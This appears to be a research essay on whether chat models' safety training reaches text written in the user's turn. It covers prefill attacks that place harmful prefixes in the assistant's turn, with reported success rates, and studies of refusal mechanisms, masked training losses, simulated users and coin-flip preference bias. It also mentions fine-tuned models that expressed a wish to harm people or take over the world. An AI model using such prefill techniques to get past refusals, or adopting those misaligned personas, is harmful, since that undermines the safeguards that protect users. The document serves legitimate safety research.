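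Yang and colleagues tested a short fixed prefix and a 500-token one, and had a separate model judge whether each continuation was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful continuations for one set of 313 dangerous requests.

| Model | Short prefix | Short prefix with J-Anchor | 500 tokens | 500 tokens with J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
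| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

To check that refusal was what mattered, they also pushed the activations in random directions. For the Llama and Qwen models, this left 35% to 50% of continuations harmful after the short prefix, so the direction mattered. For Gemma 4 E4B, random pushes worked almost as well as J-Anchor, reducing the rate to 0.3%. Harmful text may disappear in that model because almost any disturbance disrupts it. If so, a low harmful rate is weak evidence that the model turned back, just as the larger Gemma 4's repeated words in the user's turn did not show that it was harmless.

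### What the user's turn should be compared with

Current open-weight models from all the major families remain vulnerable to harmful prefixes in the assistant's turn. The essay's remark that assistants often reverse course can still be true of Qwen 3 32B. The most similar model measured is Qwen3 8B. About a third of its continuations were not harmful after the short prefix, and a person reading samples might well call that "often". After 500 tokens, only about 9% were not harmful.

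These figures can't simply replace the missing rate. Qwen3 8B is a quarter of the size, and Yang and colleagues turned off its reasoning before the test. They also counted harmful continuations, so the remainder includes vague or broken text as well as true reversals. The wording of the prefix matters too. In Kwon's test, the same correction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short prefix, but in at most 12% after a long one that committed the model to detailed instructions. The harmful user message in the essay opened with a stated plan, which is neither a short affirmative phrase nor the first part of an answer.

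Still, these measurements change how to interpret a result from the user's turn. Suppose a model continued harmful user messages in 80% of samples. If the model always turned back in the assistant's turn, that would suggest safety training had no effect outside the assistant's role. But Qwen3 8B continues in 67.7% of samples in the assistant's turn, and a tester would need a few hundred samples per turn to establish a difference of 12 percentage points. With 500-token prefixes, the rate in the assistant's turn is already above 90%, so a tester would learn almost nothing from the comparison. Testing a short prefix in both turns of the same model leaves more room for a difference.

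## Which tokens safety training changes

Developers usually train models to produce only the assistant's text, so safety training might not affect the user's turn. But the model uses the same parameters for both turns, so the effects can carry over. Experiments suggest that models detect harm while processing the user's message, but that the tendency to refuse forms mostly at the tokens between that message and the assistant's reply.

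### The masked loss

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of example conversations. A training program computes a loss, which is higher when the model gave the actual tokens lower probabilities, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For a conversation with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the usual loss is

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

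The mask *m*ₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives this formula for a model that reasons about images, and other recent training reports describe the same kind of mask. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) assigns a 1 to the assistant's reasoning, its commands to software tools, its visible replies and the token that ends a reply, and a 0 to system instructions, user messages and tool results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that computing the loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorize the prompts instead of learning to respond.

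Suppose a training conversation consists of a user's request, "Help me forge signatures", and the reply "I can't help". The example below uses invented probabilities and leaves out the role tags, which also get a 0.

| Token | Turn | *m* | P | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | user | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| me | user | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| forge | user | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| signatures | user | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
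| end of turn | user | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| I | assistant | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| can't | assistant | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| help | assistant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of turn | assistant | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The loss is 4.61. If training doubles the probability of "can't", the loss falls by 0.69. If the probability of "forge" falls to a hundredth of its value, the model becomes much worse at predicting this user, but the loss stays the same because it excludes the user's tokens. For the same reason, the dangerous requests in safety data do not directly teach the model that users make such requests.

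A mask can also exclude some of the assistant's own text. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose loss covers only the last assistant turn of each training example. Qi and colleagues' recovery training also leaves the harmful opening out of the loss, so the model is trained to produce only the refusal.

Reinforcement learning has the same limit. In a simple version, the change to the parameters is proportional to

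*A* · Σ *m*ₜ ∇log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *A* is how far the reply's score was above or below average, and the gradient ∇ gives how strongly each parameter affects a token's log-probability. The user's message normally comes from a dataset or another program, so training does not reward the model for writing it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two replies to the same message, so the message's probability would cancel out. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) note in *From Simulation to Enaction* that both kinds of post-training typically train only the assistant's outputs.

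### How training still reaches the user's turn

A zero in the mask removes a token from the loss, but it doesn't protect the model's predictions for that token. Let *u* be a possible next token in some user's message and *c* the text before it. After one small training step of size η on an assistant's reply, the log-probability of *u* changes by approximately

η Σ *m*ₜ [∇log P(*u* | *c*) · ∇log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)]

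The dot product multiplies the two lists of parameter effects entry by entry and sums the results. The sum is positive if the changes that make the reply more likely also tend to make *u* more likely. It is zero only if the effects are unrelated or happen to cancel. For example, training the model to write "can't" after "I" in assistant turns could also make it more likely to write "I can't get my dough to rise" in a user turn. The model can learn to use the role tag to distinguish the two cases, but the loss doesn't require this.

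Training also changes how the model processes the user's message. The model predicts the assistant's reply using activations it computed from that message, and training adjusts the parameters that produce those activations. A model that learns to refuse may therefore become better at detecting danger before the user's message ends. The model also uses these activations to predict the user's next word, so information about the danger is available for that prediction, though the model may not use it.

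Training only on the assistant's turns can greatly change the user turns a model writes. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 2B on about 5,000 examples made from 200 difficult mathematics problems, with loss only on the assistant's turns. Before and after this training, they had the model answer questions from two unrelated benchmarks and then write the user's next message. The share of these messages that reacted meaningfully to the answer rose from 1% to 2% before training to between 46% and 48% afterwards. It reached 9% to 10% in a version trained by reinforcement learning, which also targeted only the assistant's replies.

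This experiment was unrelated to safety, and the training affected more than the model's conversational habits, since its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. There is also some evidence of transfer for harmlessness. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found persona leakage that fine-tuning on assistant turns alone could weaken or reverse.

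### What the test should show in each case

Suppose a base model continues a harmful prefix in 95% of samples, and the chat model made from it continues the same prefix in 65% when the prefix is in the assistant's turn. If refusal depends entirely on the assistant's tag, the chat model should still continue the prefix in about 95% of samples when it is in the user's turn. Disclaimers should then be about as common as in the base model's text, and adding the assistant's tag after the harmful passage should bring refusals back.

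If refusal depends on harmful content wherever it occurs, the rate in the user's turn should be close to 65%. The model should also turn away from harmful content in text without role tags, such as a page from a thriller in which a character explains a plan.

If both the tag and the content matter, the rate should fall between 65% and 95%. The model might also stay on the dangerous subject but make the user vaguer or more apologetic, which a tester who counted only reversals would miss. Qwen 3 continued harmful text more reliably in the user's turn, which is consistent with refusal that depends on both the tag and the content, or on the tag alone. If the prefixes were comparable, this result is hard to reconcile with refusal that depends on content alone.

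These predictions apply only to models that, unlike Gemma 4, can still write as a user.

### Refusal forms after the request

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families to see how much refusal depends on the template tokens between the request and the reply.

They first compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length, measuring where the model's attention went just before it began to reply. For harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request towards the template. One attention head in Llama 3 8B focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but on the word "assistant" in the role tag when the request was harmful.

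Attention alone doesn't show what causes a refusal, so the researchers also replaced some of the model's internal values while it processed a harmful request. They used values from a harmless request, and replaced them either at the words of the request or at the template tokens. A probe then estimated whether the model was about to comply. Replacing the template values in a few attention heads moved the model strongly towards compliance. Replacing the values at the request had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even when the researchers changed many more heads.

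The template tokens come after the request, so the model has gathered information about the request at those tokens. The result therefore means that the decision to refuse relies on a summary of the content stored there, not that the model ignores the content. An unfinished user message doesn't have these tokens, so it lacks the summary.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates recognizing harm from refusing by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped these requests by whether they were harmful, while its activations at the last template token grouped them by whether the model was going to refuse.

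Researchers tested whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No", even though the same change could make a model refuse an ordinary request. The harmfulness signal can therefore be present in the user's turn without the refusal signal.

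One observation behind this work comes very close to testing the user's turn. In a summary of the paper, the researchers report that chat models refused harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, so that the input ended inside the user's message, as it does in the prefill test. But they measured refusal by searching for standard phrases such as "Sorry", so a model that continued writing as the user would count as not refusing, whatever it wrote. The drop shows that the template triggers the assistant's refusals, but it doesn't show whether the text in the user's turn became more harmful.

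Training can teach a model to associate refusal with a string unrelated to danger. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), every safety reply in the training data began with "Thank you for asking!" and then explained the problem with the request. The resulting models refused more harmless requests than models trained on the same explanations without the opening phrase. The assistant's tag is also a fixed string, but it comes before every helpful answer as well as every refusal in the training data. A model therefore can't use the tag alone to decide when to refuse, and has to combine it with evidence of harm.

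The stage of training may also affect how closely a trait is tied to the tag. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of OLMo 3 32B, its uncertainty about the next token, as it read its own replies and other models' replies. The model's developers have released a version from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain when reading its own text, but only if the text was in an assistant's turn. After DPO, this was also true in the user's turn and without a template, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. Recognizing one's own text is different from refusing, but if refusal developed in the same way, it would extend to the user's turn only in the later stages.

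### The same statement under different tags

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of role tags without any harmful content. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, they wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant contradict each other about trivial matters. The user might say that a cup is blue and the assistant that it is red, after which the model has to name the cup's color. Each speaker had the last word equally often. The researchers scored a model by how often its answers matched each side:

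bias = (*N*(user) − *N*(assistant)) / (*N*(user) + *N*(assistant))

A score of 1 means the model always sides with the user, and −1 means it always sides with the assistant. The tests covered 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models. The open-weight base models were close to neutral, while most of those trained to follow instructions strongly favored the user. Those trained to reason before answering showed little bias. The commercial models varied more. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had scores approaching 0.8, but GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models had little or no bias.

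To find the cause of the bias towards the user, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct further in different ways. DPO on either of two common collections of preference judgments raised the bias in both models. Supervised fine-tuning on each of three datasets of worked solutions and reasoning traces lowered it. Training meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, made only a small difference. In the samples of reasoning the researchers read from two models, the models mostly looked for the latest value, with little regard for who had given it.

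The bias was also easy to change on purpose. A few hundred steps of DPO on conversations about colors or numbers could make a model favor either speaker, and the change carried over to debates about philosophy and public policy.

These results show that models learn to treat the same words differently depending on the tag, and that common training methods can increase or reduce this difference. They are only indirect evidence about prefilled user turns, because the model always answered as the assistant. A model could give more weight to users' statements than to its own and still write a user who abandons a dangerous plan. Since reasoning models showed lower bias, it would be worth comparing harmful user turns from the same model before and after reasoning training.

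### Training that might transfer differently

Developers could change which tokens the loss covers, what the reward measures or what the base model learns. No published study appears to have tested any of these approaches on harmful user turns.

The most direct change is to give user tokens some weight in the loss. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes training on the user's instruction and the reply, but not the template tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that, across five models, a low to moderate weight on prompts and a higher weight on replies gave the best results. A small Turkish chat model, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), uses a prompt weight of 0.2.

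This would not automatically make the user's turn safer. With a weight of 0.2 in the forgery example, the loss rises from 4.61 to 7.51, and "forge" adds as much to it as "can't". Training would make both the dangerous request and the refusal more likely. A model trained this way on ordinary safety data could become better at writing requests from users with harmful plans.

A developer would need examples of users who start a dangerous message and then abandon it to teach a model reversals in the user's turn. Real users seldom do this, so the training would make the model less accurate at predicting them, a drawback for researchers who want realistic simulated users. Some of these researchers train models with the opposite mask, which puts the loss on the user's words. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes one such method, which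 also trains the model to end the user's turn.

OpenAI changed what the reward measures. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier training taught models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead. One scoring model rates its safety *s* from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness *h* on the same scale, and the reward is

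*r* = *h* · *s*

An answer that clearly breaks the safety rules earns no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer earns its helpfulness score *h*, so a curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 earns 0.1 and a general overview with *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, this training made replies safer when the user's purpose was unclear and made little difference to safety when it was openly malicious. Safe replies to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale, because the model more often offered a harmless alternative.

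Safe-completion training might transfer to user messages more than refusal training does. At its shallowest, refusal training teaches a few opening words that make sense only for an assistant. A model rewarded for leaving out dangerous details has to judge its text as it writes, and it could apply the same judgment to a user's message. But safe-completion training still scores the assistant's final reply, so the model could equally learn that only assistants leave such details out. If the training did transfer, the user's message might stay on a dangerous subject but become vague, without any reversal.

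Filtering pretraining data changes what a model learns before chat training introduces user and assistant turns. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain it in either turn. It could still write a user turn in which someone wants to make one and gives confident but wrong instructions, so graders would see the benefit of filtering only if they checked whether the instructions worked.

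## How well chat models write the user's part

The harmful-user test works only on a model that can write as a user. Many chat models do this badly even in harmless conversations, copying the previous question or continuing as the assistant. Models trained to write as users do better in some respects. But most simulated users are still ordinary chat models, and they are often too polite and cooperative to test an assistant well.

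### Generating the user's next message

Apart from their training experiment, Shekkizhar and colleagues measured how well 11 open-weight models write users as released. They give a model a question *q* and an answer *a*, add the tag that opens a user turn and let the model continue:

*u* = *M*(*q*, *a*)

Here *M* is the model and *u* is the user message it generates. The model has no instruction to play a user, so *u* reflects the text that training has made likely after the user's tag.

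In the self-generated setting, the model writes the user's reply to its own answer to a benchmark question, which tests mathematics, science or following precise instructions. In the held-out setting, the researchers remove the user's last message from an existing conversation and have the model write a replacement. This shows whether the model can react to an answer it didn't write. The 11 models were eight sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7.

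A message counts as a genuine follow-up if it reacts to something specific in the conversation. For example, after writing two versions of a cover letter, GLM-4.7 continued as a user who found the concise one too long. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged each message. It agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of these decisions, but on 58.5% when the label also had to name the type of failure. A smaller judge accepted 26.6% of the messages in the held-out conversations, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted 18.5%.

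When the program always chose the most probable token, the models rarely wrote genuine follow-ups. Five of the eight Qwen3.5 models wrote none after 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The share of problems solved rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, so being good at answering questions did not make a model good at writing the user's turn. Each model family also failed in a different way. The table covers all five benchmarks.

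| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer, repeated or continued | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Notes on planning an answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Nothing, or a few tokens | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Garbled text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| A new task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

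Gemma 4's repeated word and its switch to the assistant's voice are therefore not unusual, and such failures can also happen when the subject is harmless. One possible cause is that much of the training data contains only one question and answer, so the model learned to predict a new question after the user's tag. The held-out results fit this explanation. Qwen3.5 2B wrote genuine follow-ups in 36.7% of conversations about health, compared with 2% or less on the benchmarks.

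Some models could react to an answer but needed a stronger cue. When the researchers cut off about the last quarter of each mathematics answer, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55%, with messages such as requests to complete the answer. The larger gpt-oss model's rate rose from 0% to 24%, but Qwen3.5 27B's stayed at 0%.

### Temperature, size and further training

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses each token. If the model gives a possible next token *v* the score *z*ᵥ, then at temperature *T*

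P(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*_w/*T*)

where the sum runs over every possible token *w*. At *T* = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, and as *T* approaches zero it always takes the top token.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.5 27B's follow-up rate from 0% to 22% on the mathematics problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on difficult science questions. The model had given sensible user messages some probability at temperature 0, but a copy of the question was more likely. The larger gpt-oss model reached only 0.1% on mathematics at temperature 1. A tester who always takes the top token could likewise miss a reversal or a disclaimer that the model would write in a fifth of random samples.

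Model size predicted the follow-up rate poorly at any temperature. At *T* = 1, on one set of instruction-following tasks, the rate was 43.7% for the largest Qwen3.5 model and 27.7% for the smallest, but only 13.3% for one with 35 billion parameters. Further training helped more consistently. The supervised fine-tuning that made Qwen3.5 2B a better user writer also made it worse at mathematics, but reinforcement learning did not. It raised the follow-up rate on health conversations from 36.7% to 46.5%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 62.9% to 67.4%.

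The harmful-user test is probably easier than this one because it gives the model half a message to imitate, and there is usually no earlier question to copy. Qwen 3 32B passed a small version of it when it completed the message about installing Python packages. So a model with a low follow-up rate may still be suitable for the harmful-user test, but a tester has to check each model on harmless messages first.

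### A model trained to be the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict only the user's messages in about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They gave each model a short summary of what the user wanted, so researchers could later steer it towards a task. Each model also learned a special token for ending the conversation. The larger of the two models, UserLM-8b, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B.

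One measure of success was perplexity, which shows how surprised a model is by real text. For *N* tokens *x*₁, …, *x*_N it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

On real user messages from a dataset not used in training, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 and the chat version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 36.3. A perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

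Naous and colleagues also tried starting from chat models, which gave higher perplexity than base models at both sizes. Perplexity was 27.3 with the larger chat model and 18.5 with the smaller one. A detector of AI-written text gave the user messages an average 80% chance of being human when training started from the 8B base model, but 57% when it started from the chat version. The chat version was slightly better at keeping to the user's role and goal. The researchers suggest that assistant training, which often uses synthetic text, moves a model away from the way people write. This is further evidence that post-training affects the user's lines, and training on about a million examples did not remove the effect.

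Before the user training, though, the 8B base model had a perplexity of 40.9 on the same messages, slightly worse than the chat model. One likely reason is that the base model had not learned the chat format. This complicates using a base model as the comparison in the harmful-user test, since it might write poor user messages for reasons unrelated to safety.

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with chat models instructed to play a user. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant admits it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user wouldn't have an answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, gave one in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had. A detector of AI-written text gave GPT-4o's messages a 3% chance of being human, compared with 90% for messages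 people had written.

The type of simulated user also changed how capable an assistant appeared. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues see the lower figure as more realistic, but part of the drop may come from UserLM-8b's faults. For this experiment they had to filter out messages that repeated an earlier one word for word, and they blocked the model from starting messages with certain words it overused.

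A comparison with people supports that doubt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, below many ordinary chat models. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think assistants did badly with UserLM-8b because it struggled to follow complicated role-play instructions, not because it was more realistic.

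### Broken text can look safe

If a tester counts only harmful continuations, failures like Gemma 4's can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models each continue 100 harmful user messages. Model A writes 60 harmful continuations and 40 reversals. Model B writes 30 harmful continuations, 10 reversals and 60 texts that repeat a word, stop immediately or switch to the assistant's voice. Model B has half as many harmful continuations, but it wrote as a user only 40 times, and 75% of those continuations were harmful, compared with 60% for model A.

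Leaving out the broken texts isn't always right either, because safety training might have caused some of them. Testers can check this by also giving the model harmless unfinished messages. If model B breaks down on 60% of those too, the harmful content probably has little to do with the breakdowns. If it breaks down on only 5%, something about harmful text is disrupting it, and the tester should report that as a separate effect.

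Slips into the assistant's voice are especially misleading. A model like gpt-oss, which usually continues as the assistant, might decline the request in a turn still tagged as the user's. This would look like a user having second thoughts, but it would be persona leakage, not evidence that the model predicts harmless users. A grader should therefore decide who seems to be speaking before deciding whether the text is harmful.

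### Simulated users who are too harmless

A model can also have the opposite fault and write users who are coherent but too well behaved. This matters because developers use simulated users to test assistants where experiments on real people would be risky. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of people with mental health problems. One model, the Observer, turns a patient's profile into a network of causes, such as anxiety that makes it hard to concentrate. Another model, the Actor, plays the patient. Its training favors conversations from which the Observer can reconstruct the network.

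Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from SimAI and three other simulators, and gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.6 out of 5. Li and colleagues then tested three assistants in long conversations with 42 simulated users. GPT-4o had the highest risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The assistants' failures included agreeing too much with harmful reasoning. Li and colleagues caution that these results depend on how well the simulator represents real patients.

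Some chat models cannot stay in character as a vulnerable user. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which describes a safety test involving users with delusions, reports that the closed models tried in the user's role often broke character after a harmful reply from the assistant and flagged the content. A real user might have taken that reply as confirmation, and the assistant would then have had to respond to a worsening delusion. The simulated user's objection alerts the assistant to the problem, so the test could overstate the assistant's safety. The researchers used the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B instead. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a trial of seven models to find one that would play high-risk users without frequent refusals, disclaimers or referrals to helplines. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both comparisons were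 informal, with no published rates.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, did measure how well models play unpleasant characters. They had models play 800 characters from fiction, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model looked for departures from each character's traits and scored the performance as

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

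Here *D* is the total of the deductions, *D*ₘ is the largest single deduction and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene that called for subtle manipulation, Claude Opus 4.1 instead had the two villains shout threats at each other.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, noting that Claude models did worse as villains than their general ability would suggest. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself, because they did not test the same models with and without safety training, and Qwen3-Max had the lowest villain score. Models also lost more points on loyalty when playing moral paragons than on cruelty when playing villains, so some of the difficulty is unrelated to malice.

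Simulated patients show a milder form of the problem. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models playing depressed patients with human patients, some of them played by actors, in counselling conversations. After 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still describing their problems without much reflection. The simulated patients began to move past this stage by about the third turn, and their messages soon became more positive. A test that used them would contain little of the prolonged distress it was meant to examine. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the difficulty of imitating depressed speech to safety training, but they did not test this explanation.

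Chat models can also exaggerate distress. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models played mildly depressed patients and filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Their median score was 12, although mild depression means a score of 5 to 9. On several questionnaires, real people with the same total score varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models, which reported nearly every symptom. Harmlessness training alone is unlikely to make simulated patients seem more ill, so at least part of the problem is that the models play a stereotype.

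The customer-service experiment gives some idea of how much an unrealistic simulated user can skew test results. Zhou and colleagues found that the assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people. There is no equivalent figure for hostile or distressed users in safety tests.

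Simulators based on ordinary chat models usually write the user's lines in the assistant's turn, where the model is instructed to play the user. Training to refuse applies directly in that turn, so a simulated user's breaking character is only weak evidence of what the same model would write under the user's tag. Qwen 3 will continue a harmful user message, which suggests that a model writing under the user's tag might simulate a hostile user more convincingly. The simulated user would also be harder to steer, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions as the assistant.

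## Signs that the assistant's preferences affect other text

Training a model's assistant can change text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. When Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message about a coin flip, the coin usually landed on the side that gave the assistant a task it preferred. The same model never continued the opening of a weapons document, even without a chat template. Open-weight models have a similar coin-flip bias, but nobody has established what causes it.

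### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues reported both observations in their article on the persona selection model, a theory of what post-training does. In this theory, each training reply serves as evidence about the assistant's character, giving more weight to the kinds of character who would have written it and less to the others. The trained model still predicts what a character would write, but the assistant's character is much more clearly defined.

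The theory accounts for some strange results of fine-tuning. Models trained to put security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The training examples didn't mention either, but somebody who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious, since writing it was then just following instructions. In another experiment, models trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

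The coin flip tests whether this account is complete. If it were, only the assistant would be harmless, and the model would have no reason to make a user or the author of a document harmless too.

### A coin flip in the user's turn

In the experiment, a user tells the assistant that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it gets. One is a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, such as calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and the other is one it dislikes, such as writing a program to help with a mass poisoning. The user announces the flip, but the message stops just before the result, so the model has to write the result as the user.

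A model that only predicted what users write should treat the coin as fair. When heads was assigned to the dice problem, Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and something else 11% of the time.

Marks and colleagues made 50 variants from five liked tasks, five disliked tasks and the two ways of assigning them to heads and tails. Every pair of tasks appears both ways round, so a general habit of writing "heads" would cancel out in the average. They also normalized the probabilities to leave out the other continuations:

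P(preferred side) = *p*(preferred) / [*p*(preferred) + *p*(other side)]

In the dice example, this gives 0.88 / 0.89, or about 99%. Across the 50 variants, Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred side a substantially higher probability, while its base model typically gave each side around 50%. The bias must therefore come from later training. Ordinary text could contain a similar bias, for instance if coins in stories tend to land well for the hero, but the base model learned from such text and still treated the coin as fair.

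The experiment can't show whether the bias reflects the assistant's preferences or only an avoidance of harm, because the disliked tasks were all harmful and the liked ones harmless. A coin flip between two harmless tasks, one the assistant enjoys and one it finds tedious, would help separate these explanations.

### The same bias in open-weight models

Nguyen repeated the experiment with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, pairing each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones. Each of the 100 pairs appeared in four versions, which varied which side of the coin was assigned to each task and which task came first. The bias is the average of P(harmless side) − P(harmful side), so 0 means a fair coin and 1 means the coin always lands on the harmless side. The table shows the bias as the probability of the harmless side.

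| Chat model | Bias | Probability of the harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79% |

The base models stayed close to the even odds of a fair coin, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Larger chat models generally had a stronger bias, and the largest one in Nguyen's main comparison favored the harmless side by almost the same margin as Sonnet 4.5. A small Gemma model slightly favored the harmful side, which Nguyen could not explain. The bias also appeared when the prompt was plain text without a chat template, so it doesn't depend on the user's role tag.

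Nguyen found that the bias in OLMo 3.1 32B was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared at the DPO stage. The OLMo model in Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment also began to recognize its own text outside the assistant's turn at that stage. The DPO data consisted of better and worse chat replies. A related model, trained to reason before answering, went through DPO on data about the quality of reasoning and did not develop the bias. This suggests that the bias depends more on the content of the training data than on the training method.

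Training the assistant to behave badly also changed the coin's bias. Nguyen tested versions of the chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The users in that training data made ordinary, harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports version had a bias of −0.14 and the financial version −0.17, so both favored the harmful side. The medical version was close to neutral. In Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, the bias shrank but stayed positive.

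These results count against the simple explanation that the models learned what users are like from their training data. Safety training data contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful tasks, not fewer. The fine-tuning on bad advice also changed the coin results, even though it provided no new evidence about users.

Nguyen also asked the assistants directly which task in each pair they would rather do. The more strongly an assistant preferred the harmless task, the more the coin tended to favor it. The correlation was 0.46 across pairs in six models. But an especially harmful task could cause both a strong preference and a strong coin-flip bias, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other.

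### A weapons document without a chat template

The coin flip changes a single word, and both possible words are harmless. The other observation by Marks and colleagues is closer to the harmful-user test. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document explaining how to make a biological weapon, with no role tags. The model always changed the subject immediately and never added to the instructions. They write that post-trained models in general strongly resist producing certain kinds of extremely harmful text, even outside the assistant's turn.

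This looks like the clearest known case of a model avoiding harm in text without an assistant, but the evidence is weaker than for the coin flip. Marks and colleagues don't report how many samples they took, so the model might still continue the document occasionally. They also don't report a comparison with the base model or with a harmless document of the same form.

Both comparisons matter because models often change the subject in text without a template. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, and it treated the request as part of a programming notebook. It closed the quotation marks and wrote the technical details that usually end such a file. A base model might do the same, since unlabelled text can come from any kind of document.

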